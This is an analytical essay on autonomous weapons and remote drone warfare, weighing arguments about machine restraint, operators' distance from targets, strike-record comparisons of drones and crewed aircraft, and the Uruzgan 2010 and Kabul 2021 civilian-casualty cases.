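A machine that feels no anger doesn't necessarily have good judgement. It won't shoot a farmer out of revenge, as an angry soldier might, but it might still shoot him because it misidentifies his hoe as a rifle.

Arkin's list of the causes of atrocity includes soldiers' revenge and frustration, but also unclear orders and pressure from above to produce a high body count. His reasons why people kill civilians in war include ethnic cleansing, forcing a population to comply, and serving the strategy. He notes that this sort of thinking is alien to AI, but leaders who pursue such policies could still use machines to carry them out. Even without vengeful soldiers, a commander who wants a high body count can set a low evidence threshold in the software.

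*Crimes of Dispassion*, a critique of autonomous weapons, notes that systematic violence has been a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. Arkin's remedy would do most to prevent killings that troops commit against their commanders' wishes. It would do little to prevent killings that commanders want, and it might make them easier.

### Refusing an order

A commander who orders a platoon to shoot villagers depends on soldiers who may refuse. Drawing an autonomous weapon's target area around the same village removes that check. This is perhaps the best reply to Arkin, because a machine will not refuse even when it works exactly as designed.

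The historical record gives this capacity some support, but less than one might hope. When American troops killed several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, some soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, protected a group of villagers by landing between them and the troops. People survived because of him, but the refusals did not prevent the massacre. The survey from Iraq is also discouraging, because many of the troops would not commit even to reporting a comrade afterwards, which is usually easier than defying an order on the spot.

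How much people restrain an attack depends heavily on how many of them it requires. Suppose each soldier independently has a 5% chance of refusing an unlawful order. If the attack needs 20 soldiers, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it needs only one operator, the chance is 5%. Real soldiers influence each other, so the 64% figure could be far off, and a single refusal may not stop the attack. Still, refusal seems more likely when more people are needed. Automation can therefore weaken this safeguard long before anyone removes the last human from the loop, by reducing the number of people who must agree.

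Disobedience can also increase the use of force as well as restrain it. Just under 10% of the troops in the survey said that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. Commanders who want restraint need soldiers to follow orders, and a machine that stays within its limits would help them. Arkin's own research aims at a design that permits only responses within defined ethical boundaries. Such software might block an unlawful attack that many soldiers would have carried out. However, somebody controls the boundaries, and a government intent on atrocity would probably find it easier to change them than to persuade a reluctant platoon. So whether obedient machines look better than soldiers depends on whether their commanders mean to follow the law.

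### Which human, and which machine

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, disputes the fourth premise's importance more than its truth. He grants that machines are not human but asks why that should count against them. In his view, critics compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls negative emotions. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such soldier exists, least of all in combat. Because sensors and AI are improving quickly, he concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do.

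Heller argues similarly that complying with the law doesn't require compassion, that stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good, and that compassion itself sometimes leads to bad results. The first point is plausible but doesn't answer the argument about restraint, because a soldier may spare an enemy whom the law allows him to kill. An army that replaced its soldiers with machines that always obeyed the law could lose all of those acts of mercy without breaking the law.

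Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that critics of autonomous weapons have never needed to believe that people in war are mostly good. They also argue that if Heller insists on real humans, he should compare them with real machines, which learn from incomplete or unsuitable data, and not with an imagined, perfectly rational system. This seems fair. Evidence that soldiers are biased shows room for improvement, but the claim that machines will do better is a forecast that their performance has to confirm.

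Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, doubts that humans and machines can be cleanly compared. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so there is no benchmark for judging machines. Errors are also hard to attribute to either the human or the machine. For example, some targeting software treats regularly changing one's phone number as one of several signs that a person is a combatant. If the software then marks an innocent man, a person's assumption has caused the error and a machine has applied it at scale. This is a problem for Arkin and Heller, because a machine that feels no anger can still apply its makers' prejudices.

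People's judgement enters through the data, the target description and the decision to use the weapon, which is a problem for the claim that software lacks human judgement altogether. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, defends autonomous weapons on the assumption that experienced operators who know the law will use them. Heller would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". Both proposals keep people responsible for restraint but have them exercise much of it before the attack.

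Heller concedes that replacing soldiers with machines could make a democracy more willing to go to war by reducing its casualties. He calls this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, but adds that most modern weapons have had the same effect.

### Outcomes and principle

Some people would reject killing by machine even if it saved lives. Heller quotes Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than a person. Heyns wanted a person to make a new decision about each use of force.

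Heyns's objection is about who or what decides that a person will die, so it differs from the claim that a person restrains force. Suppose two armies fight identical battles. The first requires a person to approve every attack and kills 30 civilians, while the second uses autonomous weapons and kills 20. Anyone who favours human control because it reduces wrongful force should prefer the second army's methods, but Heyns could accept both numbers and still object.

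Heller answers that the principle would forbid autonomous weapons even when they reduced civilian deaths, which he thinks is unacceptable. He also argues that a machine doesn't decide anything because it carries out targeting rules that people wrote, so when it kills, a human has decided to kill. Schwarz and Renic respond that writing a rule is not the same as deciding to kill a particular person, especially as Heller admits that nobody can know in advance every target the weapon will engage. His second answer seems stronger for a narrow rule, such as attacking submarines in a closed stretch of sea, than for one that covers anybody who behaves like a fighter.

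Accident histories, experiments and strike records can provide evidence on whether human control leads to less wrongful force, but they can't settle whether killing by machine is wrong in itself. They can also help show which arrangements meet Heyns's standard, because an officer who approves a target without looking at it has not decided afresh either.

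## Distance between the operator and the target

Moving a crew out of danger removes one of Arkin's causes of hasty shooting, but it may also bring on the numbness that he expected from killing at a distance. Which effect is larger depends partly on what "distance" means, because the word covers at least four things that don't always change together:

- **Physical distance** is how far the operator is from the target.
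- **Safety from attack** is how hard it is for the enemy to hurt the operator.
- **Visual distance** is how little of the target the operator can see, and how briefly.
- **Emotional distance** is how little the operator regards the target as a person.

### How the four came apart

In *The Distance Paradox*, a study of British drone crews, Lee argues that physical and psychological distance from the target grew together for most of the history of air power. In January 1918, the British pilot James McCudden glided to within about 100 yards of a German aircraft before he fired. In the Second World War, bomber crews flew as high as 25,000 feet and could see a burning city but not the people in it. Despite the greater distance, they were hardly safer than McCudden.

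A cruise missile increases all four. In 1998 an American naval officer fired missiles from about 500 miles away at a site near Khost in Afghanistan, where US intelligence expected to find Osama bin Laden. Chapa recounts the attack in E-International Relations' *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare* and points out that the officer could neither see the target nor recall the missiles during their flight of several hours. Bin Laden had decided on the road to go to Kabul instead.

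| Operator | Physical distance | Danger to the operator | View of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCudden in 1918 | About 100 yards | High | An aircraft at close range |
| Bomber crew in the Second World War | Up to about 5 miles | High | Streets and fires, but no individuals |
| Naval officer in 1998 | About 500 miles | Low | None |
| Reaper crew | Often thousands of miles | Almost none | Detailed video, sometimes over weeks |

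The Reaper, a large armed drone, is an exception because its crew can see the target closely from far away. The crew may sit in Nevada or Lincolnshire while the aircraft circles over Syria. Lee, who interviewed 90 members of the Royal Air Force's Reaper community between 2016 and 2018, estimates that the camera at full magnification gives them a view similar to McCudden's at 100 yards. One pilot told him that a crew might watch a man for weeks, learning when he ate and when he drove to the mosque, and seeing him play with his children. After the strike, the crew would keep filming while his wife and children saw the body.

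Lee calls this the "distance paradox". Blair, a former Predator pilot, and House use the term "cognitive combat intimacy" for the attachment that can form through the camera, and they expect it to depend on how sharp the picture is and how long the operator watches. In a passage from a later book on remote warfare, quoted by the Independent Institute, Chapa similarly writes that these aircraft have "tremendously reduced visual distances" while vastly increasing physical ones.

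An operator with a good view of a target may still understand less than someone who is there. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded coalition forces in Afghanistan, warned that people looking at a flat screen think they know what is going on when they know only what they see in two dimensions. Seeing someone clearly also doesn't guarantee sympathy for them. McCudden wrote of shooting down "the Hun", and said that another German crew "deserved to die" because they had evidently neglected their training. A drone crew with an excellent camera could think the same way.

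### Safety and the cost of waiting

The philosopher Bradley Strawser gave the best-known defence of remote operation in *Moral Predators* (2010). He argues that commanders have a duty not to expose troops to risks that a justified mission doesn't require. He describes drones as the latest step in "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe" (quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, 2014). His argument is mostly about protecting the operator, but according to the blog The Other Side of History, he also claims that a pilot in no danger is less tempted to break the rules and has more opportunity to evaluate the target.

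Safety could make a crew more restrained in two ways. It reduces the harm from wrongly holding fire, H in the formula W / (W + H), so a safe crew should require stronger evidence before firing. It also gives the crew time to gather that evidence. A pilot under fire from the ground may have neither reason nor time to check whether the person beside a truck is a farmer.

Thomas, a former head of US special operations, applied the same reasoning to ships (Defense One, 2023). In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for an attacking fighter. Thomas said that there would have been no such duress with an uncrewed vessel, since the navy could let the enemy sink it and send another. But the crew's display was also at fault, according to Cummings (2006) in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. It didn't show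 how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the controllers believed that the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. Staff ashore with the same display could have made the same error, though they might have been calm enough to calculate the rate themselves.

Chapa offers the most direct evidence that remote crews use their safety to question attacks. In March 2019 he interviewed 31 Reaper crew members and support staff at two US air bases. A pilot he calls Captain Andy described a firefight in which friendly and enemy troops were about 75 metres apart. The controller on the ground, confused and under fire, gave the crew coordinates for an attack on his own position. The sensor operator, who runs the drone's camera, thought something was wrong. The crew checked and told the controller about the mistake.

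Another pilot, Lieutenant Clifton, objected to three strikes that he thought would have been legal because he felt he lacked some of the details. The controller held off each time. Clifton said it was easier to stay calm and keep the wider situation in mind in a ground station than in a fighter jet. A sensor operator recalled delaying a strike because he feared for civilians, then hitting the target later in open ground without harming any. These crews made deliberate decisions, contrary to the philosopher Robert Sparrow's prediction that operators in no danger would be more likely to wait for orders from far away and follow them.

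However, the interviews don't show that distance caused this behaviour. In one of Chapa's stories, Captain Shaun was on board the aircraft he was flying, an MC-12 surveillance plane over Afghanistan, when analysts watching his video reported two people planting a bomb in a culvert. His crew had doubts and repeatedly delayed the strike that others were preparing. When the two suspects walked up to some adults, their size showed that they were children. They had been pulling sticks out of the culvert to let the water through.

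Shaun later flew the Reaper and found it easier to stop an attack there, but he said this was because the weapon was now his own. A fighter pilot has the same authority over a weapon. Crewed aircraft at 15,000 feet over Afghanistan also faced far less danger than they would over a country with modern air defences, so their crews were probably much closer to Reaper crews in safety than in distance from the target. Chapa says he collected the interviews for first-hand perspectives, not to draw quantitative conclusions.

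The benefit of a drone crew's safety also depends on who else is in danger. When soldiers on the ground are under fire, waiting may kill them, however safe the crew is. *Distance in War* (Campo 2015), a study of American drone crews, found that the safety of friendly troops produced the highest rates of emotional response, even though the crews had never met them. Lee found that many British crew members saw themselves as protectors. One of them, Ross, told him that he felt relief after completing a strike but was troubled by those that were called off, because he might have left someone alive who would go on to kill. An operator like Ross may feel considerable pressure to fire without being in any danger.

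Governments may be more willing to use force when their own personnel are safe, as Heller conceded about autonomous weapons. Chapa credits Kaag and Kreps with the strongest version of this "moral hazard" argument about drones. A safe crew could take more care over each strike in a campaign that their government would not have started if it had needed to send pilots.

### Distance and reluctance to kill

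Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer and psychologist, made the opposing argument in *On Killing* (1995). He holds that most people strongly resist killing another person and that this resistance weakens with distance. His scale runs from hand-to-hand fighting, where resistance is highest, through knives, bayonets, pistols and rifles to bombers and artillery. According to Cummings, he reports many refusals to kill at close quarters and virtually none at long range.

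The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Grossman relies in part on Marshall's disputed figures for how few soldiers fired. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing On Killing Remotely* (2022), a review of Wayne Phelps's book extending Grossman's thesis to drones, traces this line of research back to the same figures. Other things also change with distance on Grossman's scale. A man with a bayonet sees his enemy's face and may be about to die himself, so a refusal to attack could come from fear as easily as from conscience. An artillery crew works as a team with an officer watching, and usually can't see the people it is shelling. It isn't obvious where a Reaper crew belongs on the scale, because they are farther away than any artillery crew but have a view more like a sniper's.

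Grossman's account covers drones because he holds that a screen creates distance of its own. He calls this "mechanical" distance, and includes thermal sights and television pictures in it. Cummings developed the idea for engineers in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) and in her later paper. She uses "moral buffer" to mean something, such as a computer interface, that sits between a person and the consequences of an action and lets the person feel less responsible. The operator may come to feel that the computer is in charge. She was particularly worried about missiles that a person could redirect to a new target within minutes, using an interface like a video game's.

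Cummings's main experimental support comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram. In the early 1960s he asked volunteers to act as "teachers" in what he said was a study of memory. Each teacher had to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after every mistake, and an experimenter pressed him to continue if he hesitated. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. Milgram ran four versions that differed in how close the learner was, with 40 men in each:

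| Position of the learner | Teachers who stopped before the strongest shock |
|---|---|
| In another room, silent apart from pounding on the wall | 35% |
| In another room, with audible protests | 37.5% |
| In the same room | 60% |
| In the same room, with the teacher pressing his hand onto a plate | 70% |

Cummings cites the first and last of these figures, though she describes the 70% only as the result when the learner was in sight. In one version 14 of 40 men refused, and in the other 28 did. Separating the teacher from the learner by a few metres and a wall accounted for most of this difference. None of the teachers was in danger, so safety can't explain it. The main change was in what the teacher could perceive, and hearing the protests without seeing the man made almost no difference. Milgram compared this to the situation of a bombardier, who knows that his bombs will cause suffering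 but has no emotional response to it.

A drone camera restores only part of what the teacher experienced in the same room as the learner in Milgram's experiments. The crew can see the target, usually without sound, but the target can't see them. Milgram's results therefore give some reason to expect that video reduces the effect of remoteness, but they don't show that video removes it.

Milgram's teachers also faced a much simpler moral question than a drone crew does, because the learner was innocent and refusing was always right. The experiment measured willingness to hurt someone under orders, not the ability to tell whom it is permissible to attack. It therefore can't show whether a crew that has lost some of its reluctance would kill more civilians or only be readier to attack enemy fighters.

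Rutchick and colleagues tested killing more directly, using ladybirds. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, participants operated a fake machine that they believed was killing the insects. Some were in the same room as the machine, while others operated it remotely, believing it was in another room or another state. People in the same room chose to kill fewer insects than those who worked remotely, but the number did not rise significantly further when participants believed the machine was in another state rather than another room. The researchers concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance, and described the result as the first experimental evidence that remoteness can increase killing.

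This result fits Milgram's, but it is even farther from a military decision. The insects threatened nobody, no evidence could have made one a better target than another, and participants had no civilians to protect. Martens and Kosloff, who used a similar method in 2012 to study whether killing escalates, made only modest claims for it. According to the British Psychological Society, they hoped such results might help people frame questions about killing in the real world.

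Another set of experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the picture. Rahwan and colleagues had people play the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. Players saw a photograph of their partner in two experiments and spoke on a video call in a third. The researchers blurred some of the faces in each experiment, and Nautilus reports that people gave less to partners whose faces were blurred. Neither safety nor physical distance differed between the groups, so the loss of visual detail seems to have been enough to make people more selfish, although dividing a small sum of money is very different from firing a missile.

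Together, the experiments support a narrower claim than Grossman's. People seem more willing to harm someone whose presence they barely perceive, but the experiments give little reason to think that a crew in Nevada will feel less reluctance than one a few miles from the target if both see the same picture of the target.

### What killing does to drone crews

Campo, an American officer who had flown both fighters and drones, tested whether remote operators experience their work as a game and so feel little after killing someone. He interviewed 111 Predator and Reaper crew members from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed people remotely. About 74% had an emotional reaction to their first strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Playing Around*. Campo puts the figure at 94% when changes in their thinking or social life are included. None of the interviewees accepted the comparison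 with a video game.

Only about a third of the operators reported negative emotions after a first kill, and many of those also felt proud of protecting friendly troops. The rate was 10% among former fighter and bomber pilots, 37% among people who had never flown a crewed aircraft or deployed to a war, and 44% among former transport or reconnaissance pilots. People who felt unprepared to kill were more likely to react badly, as were those in squadrons that didn't usually socialise after a mission. So training and socialising with colleagues may affect an operator's feelings at least as much as distance does.

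These interviews are good evidence against the strongest version of the numbness claim. They don't show that remote crews feel as much as on-board crews, because Campo had no comparison group. He acknowledges this, and concedes that distance may have dulled his subjects' reactions. They were also talking to a fellow officer about an accusation they resented, which gave them a reason not to admit finding the work easy. One very experienced British crew member told Lee that he felt "absolutely cold" during a strike and that his heart rate barely moved. Lee thought such people were rare, and most of the crew members he met described a racing heart and a rush of adrenaline.

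The effect of familiarity with the target is less clear. The pilot who described watching a man for weeks plainly saw him as a father and husband. Yet Campo found that people who had tracked a target for a long time before killing him reacted much like those who hadn't. High-definition video made no measurable difference either. These findings don't necessarily contradict Lee's. A crew that watches a man for three weeks may see him playing with his children but also laying bombs, and seeing him lay bombs may make the killing easier to accept. Campo also compared good video with better video, whereas Milgram compared a visible person with an invisible one.

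Distress after a strike comes too late to stop the missile, but it could restrain the next strike if the operator remembers it and hesitates. Around 4% of Campo's interviewees had such a strong aversion to killing that they took steps to avoid it. Half of this group told their superiors, and the rest avoided likely strikes in secret. Lee met two people who could no longer kill even a confirmed enemy fighter. One of them, Jake, had been legally free to strike either of two men but couldn't hit both, and he asked himself what right he had to choose which one would live.

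These cases show that people can remain reluctant to kill from thousands of miles away, and that this reluctance sometimes changes what they do. But the cases are few, and most involve people withdrawing from killing altogether. An operator who quietly avoids shifts on which a strike is likely shows a kind of personal restraint, but may leave the decision to a colleague, so it may not save anybody.

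Campo's more useful finding comes from 22 people who described intervening when others had directed them to strike. In every case, something "did not feel right" about the target or its surroundings. The crew sought more information and then recommended or demanded something other than an immediate attack. All 22 believed that firing at once would almost certainly have caused civilian casualties or other unintended damage.

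That is about one interviewee in five, which suggests that remote crews have real opportunities to refuse and sometimes take them. Campo gives no total for the strikes these people took part in, so the figure isn't a refusal rate, and some of the others may have had similar doubts and fired anyway. Doubts about the target seem to have stopped the 22, rather than distress over an earlier death or attachment to the person on the screen. Their accounts so far fit Strawser's argument about time and evidence better than the idea that watching someone closely makes an operator unwilling to kill him.

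According to Lee, a British Reaper pilot might fire only once for every five or six times he began seeking authority to strike. This figure also needs care, because it could reflect a cautious crew, a commander who refused permission, rules that forbade the attack or a target who went indoors.

Much of the research on drone crews is about protecting their mental health, so it measures fatigue and trauma in far more detail than the crews' decisions. A US Air Force study in 2014 found that 4.3% of drone operators had moderate to extreme symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. The more recent *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* also concentrates on the toll that targeted killing takes on American pilots and sensor operators. But an operator can be traumatised by killing and still fire just as readily the next day. Fatigue may even reduce restraint. Crew members and their partners complained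 constantly of exhaustion in Lee's interviews, and a tired operator may be less likely to notice that something is wrong.

### When remote crews are likely to hold fire

The argument that distance makes strikes safer is strongest when a remote crew has a clear picture, hours to watch, and nobody on the ground who will die if the crew waits. A crew watching the truck at the farmhouse can then find out whether children live there, and can come back the next day. The crew also needs the authority to decline to strike. Many of Chapa's interviewees said that their commanders supported pilots who held back, but he warns that other countries buying such aircraft may not give their crews the same freedom. Over undefended territory, an on-board crew with the same picture and authority might do equally well. A remote crew should have the greatest advantage where the enemy can shoot back, because an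 on-board crew there risks its life by waiting.

Remoteness is more likely to weaken restraint when the operator sees a symbol or coordinates instead of a person. Physical distance then hardly matters. An officer approving a strike from a list on a laptop could perceive less of the people in a building two miles away than a Reaper crew on another continent would. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* describes a further "cognitive" distance in such cases, because an operator with no other information has little basis for doubting what the software proposes. Showing the operator video of the target would probably strengthen restraint and make the software's proposals easier to question, but only if there is time to watch it.

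The small drones that both sides fly in Ukraine combine these conditions differently. The pilot typically wears goggles and steers a cheap quadcopter carrying explosives into its target. He may see a soldier's face in the last seconds, which ought to strengthen any reluctance he feels. But he often works within a few miles of the front, where the enemy is hunting for him with artillery and drones, so he is much less safe than a Reaper pilot in Nevada. The drone's battery may last only minutes, and if he waits too long he usually loses the drone.

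Chapa doubts that his own conclusions extend to armed quadcopters, because they may not give the operator enough awareness of what is happening around the target. Strawser's reasoning doesn't easily extend to them either. A quadcopter pilot is physically remote from the target, but he has to stay hidden and use the drone before its battery dies, so he can't watch for an hour to find out whether the target is trying to surrender.

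## What strike records show about remote and crewed aircraft

Interviews can show that some drone crews question attacks, but military records ought to be a better guide to whether their strikes harm fewer civilians than strikes by pilots in the air. The best-known comparison comes from Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses, which has close ties to the US military. He used classified data on air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and the civilian casualties they caused. Ackerman (2013) reported in *US drone strikes more deadly to Afghan civilians than manned aircraft* that Lewis found drone strikes ten times as deadly to civilians as strikes by fighter jets. President Obama had claimed in a speech in May 2013 that conventional air power was far less precise than drones.

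### What "ten times" measures

The US military has published only the study's executive summary, which contains two results that seem to conflict. Drones caused about as many civilian casualties "per incident" as crewed aircraft did, but were "an order of magnitude more likely" to cause them "per engagement". The geographer Derek Gregory quoted this passage in *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013), on his blog Geographical Imaginations. According to a later post, *Playing a blinder*, Lewis told him that an engagement is any use of force against a target, while an incident is an engagement that harms civilians.

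Drone attacks were far more likely than crewed attacks to harm civilians, but the attacks that did so hurt similar numbers of people. Suppose 1 in 100 crewed attacks and 10 in 100 drone attacks harm civilians, and each of those causes an average of four civilian casualties. Then 100 crewed attacks would cause 4 casualties and 100 drone attacks would cause 40.

Crewed aircraft could still have done more harm in total, because drones accounted for only about 5 or 6% of the weapons aircraft released. At the same invented rates, 1,900 crewed engagements would harm civilians 19 times, and 100 drone engagements would harm them 10 times. Lewis said his finding didn't mean drones had caused more casualties overall, and that he wouldn't necessarily expect the same ratio elsewhere. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, also objected to headlines about drones "killing" ten times more civilians,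 because the study covered other harm as well as deaths.

Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, cited limited training as one reason for the gap. Drone operators and analysts had learned less about how to avoid harming civilians, and commanders' demand for more drone missions left little time to teach them. Holewinski told Ackerman that fighter pilots had lowered their casualty rates after receiving clear directives and training.

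*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), an earlier Department of Defense study for which Lewis was the lead analyst, describes how such directives changed pilots' behaviour. In July 2009 General McChrystal issued new instructions on the use of force. They mostly repeated earlier ones, but he pressed his commanders about them constantly. Aircrews took monthly tests on the rules of engagement. They began to ask the soldiers requesting a strike whether they had seen a child, and some asked for the initials of the person who had identified the target. In the first half of 2010, air attacks caused about half as many civilian casualties as in the same months of 2009, although the coalition had more troops in the country and conducted more operations. This improvement came without any change in where the pilots sat, though the study stops short of saying that the directive caused it.

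If poor training explains the tenfold gap, the gap isn't an argument against remote operation itself, because an armed force can train its drone crews better. But nobody outside the government can test that explanation, because the full report and its data are classified. Duck of Minerva points out that even the definitions of "civilian" and "casualty" are unknown.

### How the mix of missions can reverse a ranking

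Commanders send drones and crewed aircraft to different targets, often under different rules. A drone might search a village for one man in ordinary clothes while a jet bombs a ridge from which fighters are shooting. The strike in the village would probably carry a higher risk of hitting the wrong person, whichever aircraft carried it out. If drones get more of the difficult strikes, they can have a worse overall record than crewed aircraft even if they are safer at each kind of strike.

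The following invented figures show how this works. Each cell gives the engagements that harmed civilians out of all engagements of that kind:

| Mission | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated target | 18 of 900 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Target in a village | 20 of 100 (20%) | 135 of 900 (15%) |
| All missions | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) | 136 of 1,000 (13.6%) |

The drones are safer than the crewed aircraft both against isolated targets and in villages, but their overall rate is more than three times as high because they fly nine-tenths of the village missions. If each type of aircraft flew half its missions against each kind of target, the rates would be 11% for crewed aircraft and 8% for drones.

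The mix of missions could fully explain a tenfold gap only if the riskiest kind of mission were at least ten times as dangerous to civilians as the safest, and drones flew a very large share of the dangerous missions. The risk could differ that much between a strike on an empty hillside and one on a crowded compound. Lewis's summary doesn't include a breakdown of missions by aircraft type, so it is unclear how much of his tenfold gap would remain if similar missions were compared. Drones might even have flown more of the safer missions, in which case the true gap would be larger.

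The Department of Defense study had the same problem when it compared operations with and without Afghan soldiers. Operations by coalition troops alone were about three times as likely to harm civilians. The study cautioned that troops might have taken Afghan partners on easier missions, and that the data did not record mission type or difficulty.

### Later comparisons

In 2016 Micah Zenko and Amelia Mae Wolf claimed an even larger gap in *Foreign Policy*. Duck of Minerva quotes their finding that drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia caused 35 times as many civilian deaths as strikes by crewed aircraft in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Barela and Plaw raised three objections in Just Security. Zenko and Wolf had compared drone "strikes", which often involve several missiles, with individual bombs and missiles dropped by other aircraft. They had compared seven years of drone strikes,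 including the much deadlier early ones, with less than two years of the campaign in Iraq and Syria. And they had used the Pentagon's very low count of civilian casualties, but only for that campaign. At the time, the Pentagon acknowledged 55 such casualties, while the monitoring group Airwars had recorded 1,595, or 29 times as many.

When Barela and Plaw compared the campaigns' casualty rates per strike for 2014 to 2016, without the Pentagon's count, the ranking reversed. The rate was 33% higher in Iraq and Syria, where crewed aircraft did most of the bombing. They don't treat this as proof that drones are safer, because both campaigns used both kinds of aircraft as well as other weapons. In Yemen in 2009, for example, a cruise missile fired from a ship killed 41 civilians, and someone comparing the campaigns carelessly would attribute those deaths to drones.

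They also note that crewed aircraft caused most of the civilian casualties from recent air strikes in Afghanistan, although drones flew most of the missions. One attack can greatly affect such figures. In October 2015 the crew aboard an AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz and killed 42 people.

Civilian deaths from drone strikes vary so much that the type of aircraft can't be the main influence on them. In Pakistan, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted more than three civilian deaths per strike under President Bush and fewer than one under Obama, according to Geographical Imaginations. Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones* notes that civilian deaths from drones fell to almost zero in Pakistan in 2013, while those in Afghanistan reportedly tripled. The CIA ran the campaign in Pakistan, and the armed forces ran the one in Afghanistan.

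Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes. Here's how* credits much of the improvement in Pakistan to a rule, adopted in 2011, that required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. A higher evidence threshold should reduce civilian deaths, but the rule can't explain the whole decline because the share of strikes that killed civilians had already dropped sharply by 2010.

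Even the number of civilian deaths depends on how researchers classify unidentified people. Lewis counted them as civilians, following the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. This raises one minimum estimate of civilian deaths in Pakistan between 2004 and 2013 from 258 to 456. Just Security objects that the presumption is a rule about whom soldiers may attack, and that statisticians have no reason to believe every unidentified person was a civilian.

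### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, two SUVs and a pickup truck full of Afghan civilians were driving through the mountains of Uruzgan province. According to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, the convoy was closing in on a dozen American special operations soldiers three and a half miles away. The soldiers took it for a Taliban force trying to outflank them.

Several groups watched the vehicles for more than four hours. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, 2011) lists a Predator crew in Nevada, video screeners in Florida, the crew of an AC-130 overhead and the special operations unit on the ground. The screeners reported a possible child, but the Predator crew disputed the report. Helicopter crews eventually fired on the convoy. They killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces-Afghanistan,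 2010).

The military investigation found that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). It also blamed command posts in Afghanistan for failing to give the ground commander the evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were no threat, CTV News reported in *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*.

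Physical distance doesn't explain the error well. The AC-130 crew watched the same vehicles from on board their aircraft and didn't correct the mistake. The helicopter crews were closer still, but they fired because they relied on an identification others had made. Gregory argues on Geographical Imaginations that the Predator crew may have felt too close to the soldiers on the ground. Drone crews liked to say that they were 18 inches from the battlefield, the distance from eye to screen. In his view, the video drew them into the soldiers' situation and made them more likely to see nearby Afghans as hostile. Gregory's view is an interpretation, but it fits Campo's finding that drone crews react most strongly when friendly troops are in danger. Remoteness did limit what the crew could see, since the video showed only a narrow area and adding screeners in Florida didn't widen it.

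Time pressure had some effect. At 5.31 a.m. the AC-130's commander warned that he was almost out of fuel and could stay only five more minutes unless he received an order to fire, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. But people had been watching for hours, and they had the less violent option of using helicopters to force the vehicles to stop so that troops could find out who was inside. The helicopters attacked before anyone tried this.

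The watchers' expectations seem to have contributed most to the mistake. Once they had decided the convoy was hostile, each exchange between the Predator crew and the controller on the ground made this seem more credible, as did comments from Afghan troops. As may have happened in Ramos's platoon, the reports weren't independent, because the watchers shared one video feed or one another's conclusions.

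The Uruzgan attack also shows a flaw in comparisons of crewed and remote aircraft. A remote crew's mistaken reports led to the deaths, but a table of crewed and remote strikes would count them against crewed aircraft. The Department of Defense study counted them under helicopters. The attack was the main reason that casualties from helicopter attacks fell by only 30% between the first halves of 2009 and 2010, while those from fixed-wing close air support fell by 73%.

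### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans. Three days later, American forces were looking for another bomber and had intelligence that he might use a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one for about eight hours as its driver visited an office, picked up colleagues and loaded containers. When he parked at home, a drone crew fired a missile. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that it killed ten civilians, including seven children. The driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water.

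Watching a driver for eight hours improves a judgement only if the watchers look for things that would distinguish a bomber from an aid worker. Otherwise, they can become more confident without learning anything about who the driver is. A bomber and an aid worker might both load heavy containers and stop at several addresses. Suppose the watchers begin at even odds and see ten such actions, each equally likely whoever the driver is. They should still be at even odds afterwards. If they wrongly treat each action as 1.5 times as likely for a bomber, the odds become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, and they end up 98% sure that the driver is a bomber.

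The official investigation pointed to this sort of error. Its *Fact sheet investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021) recommends procedures against confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust whatever fits an existing belief. It also recommends sharing information better during an operation and reviewing how crews check for civilians before a strike. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the investigation, told reporters that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch but was easy to miss. Somebody assigned to argue that the driver was innocent might have been more likely to notice the child.

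The time pressure came at the end. If Ahmadi had really been a bomber, letting him drive away could have cost many lives. That risk lowered the amount of evidence needed to strike, and might have justified striking at 60 or 70% certainty if the evidence had supported those figures. It doesn't justify treating a day of ordinary errands as proof that he was a bomber.

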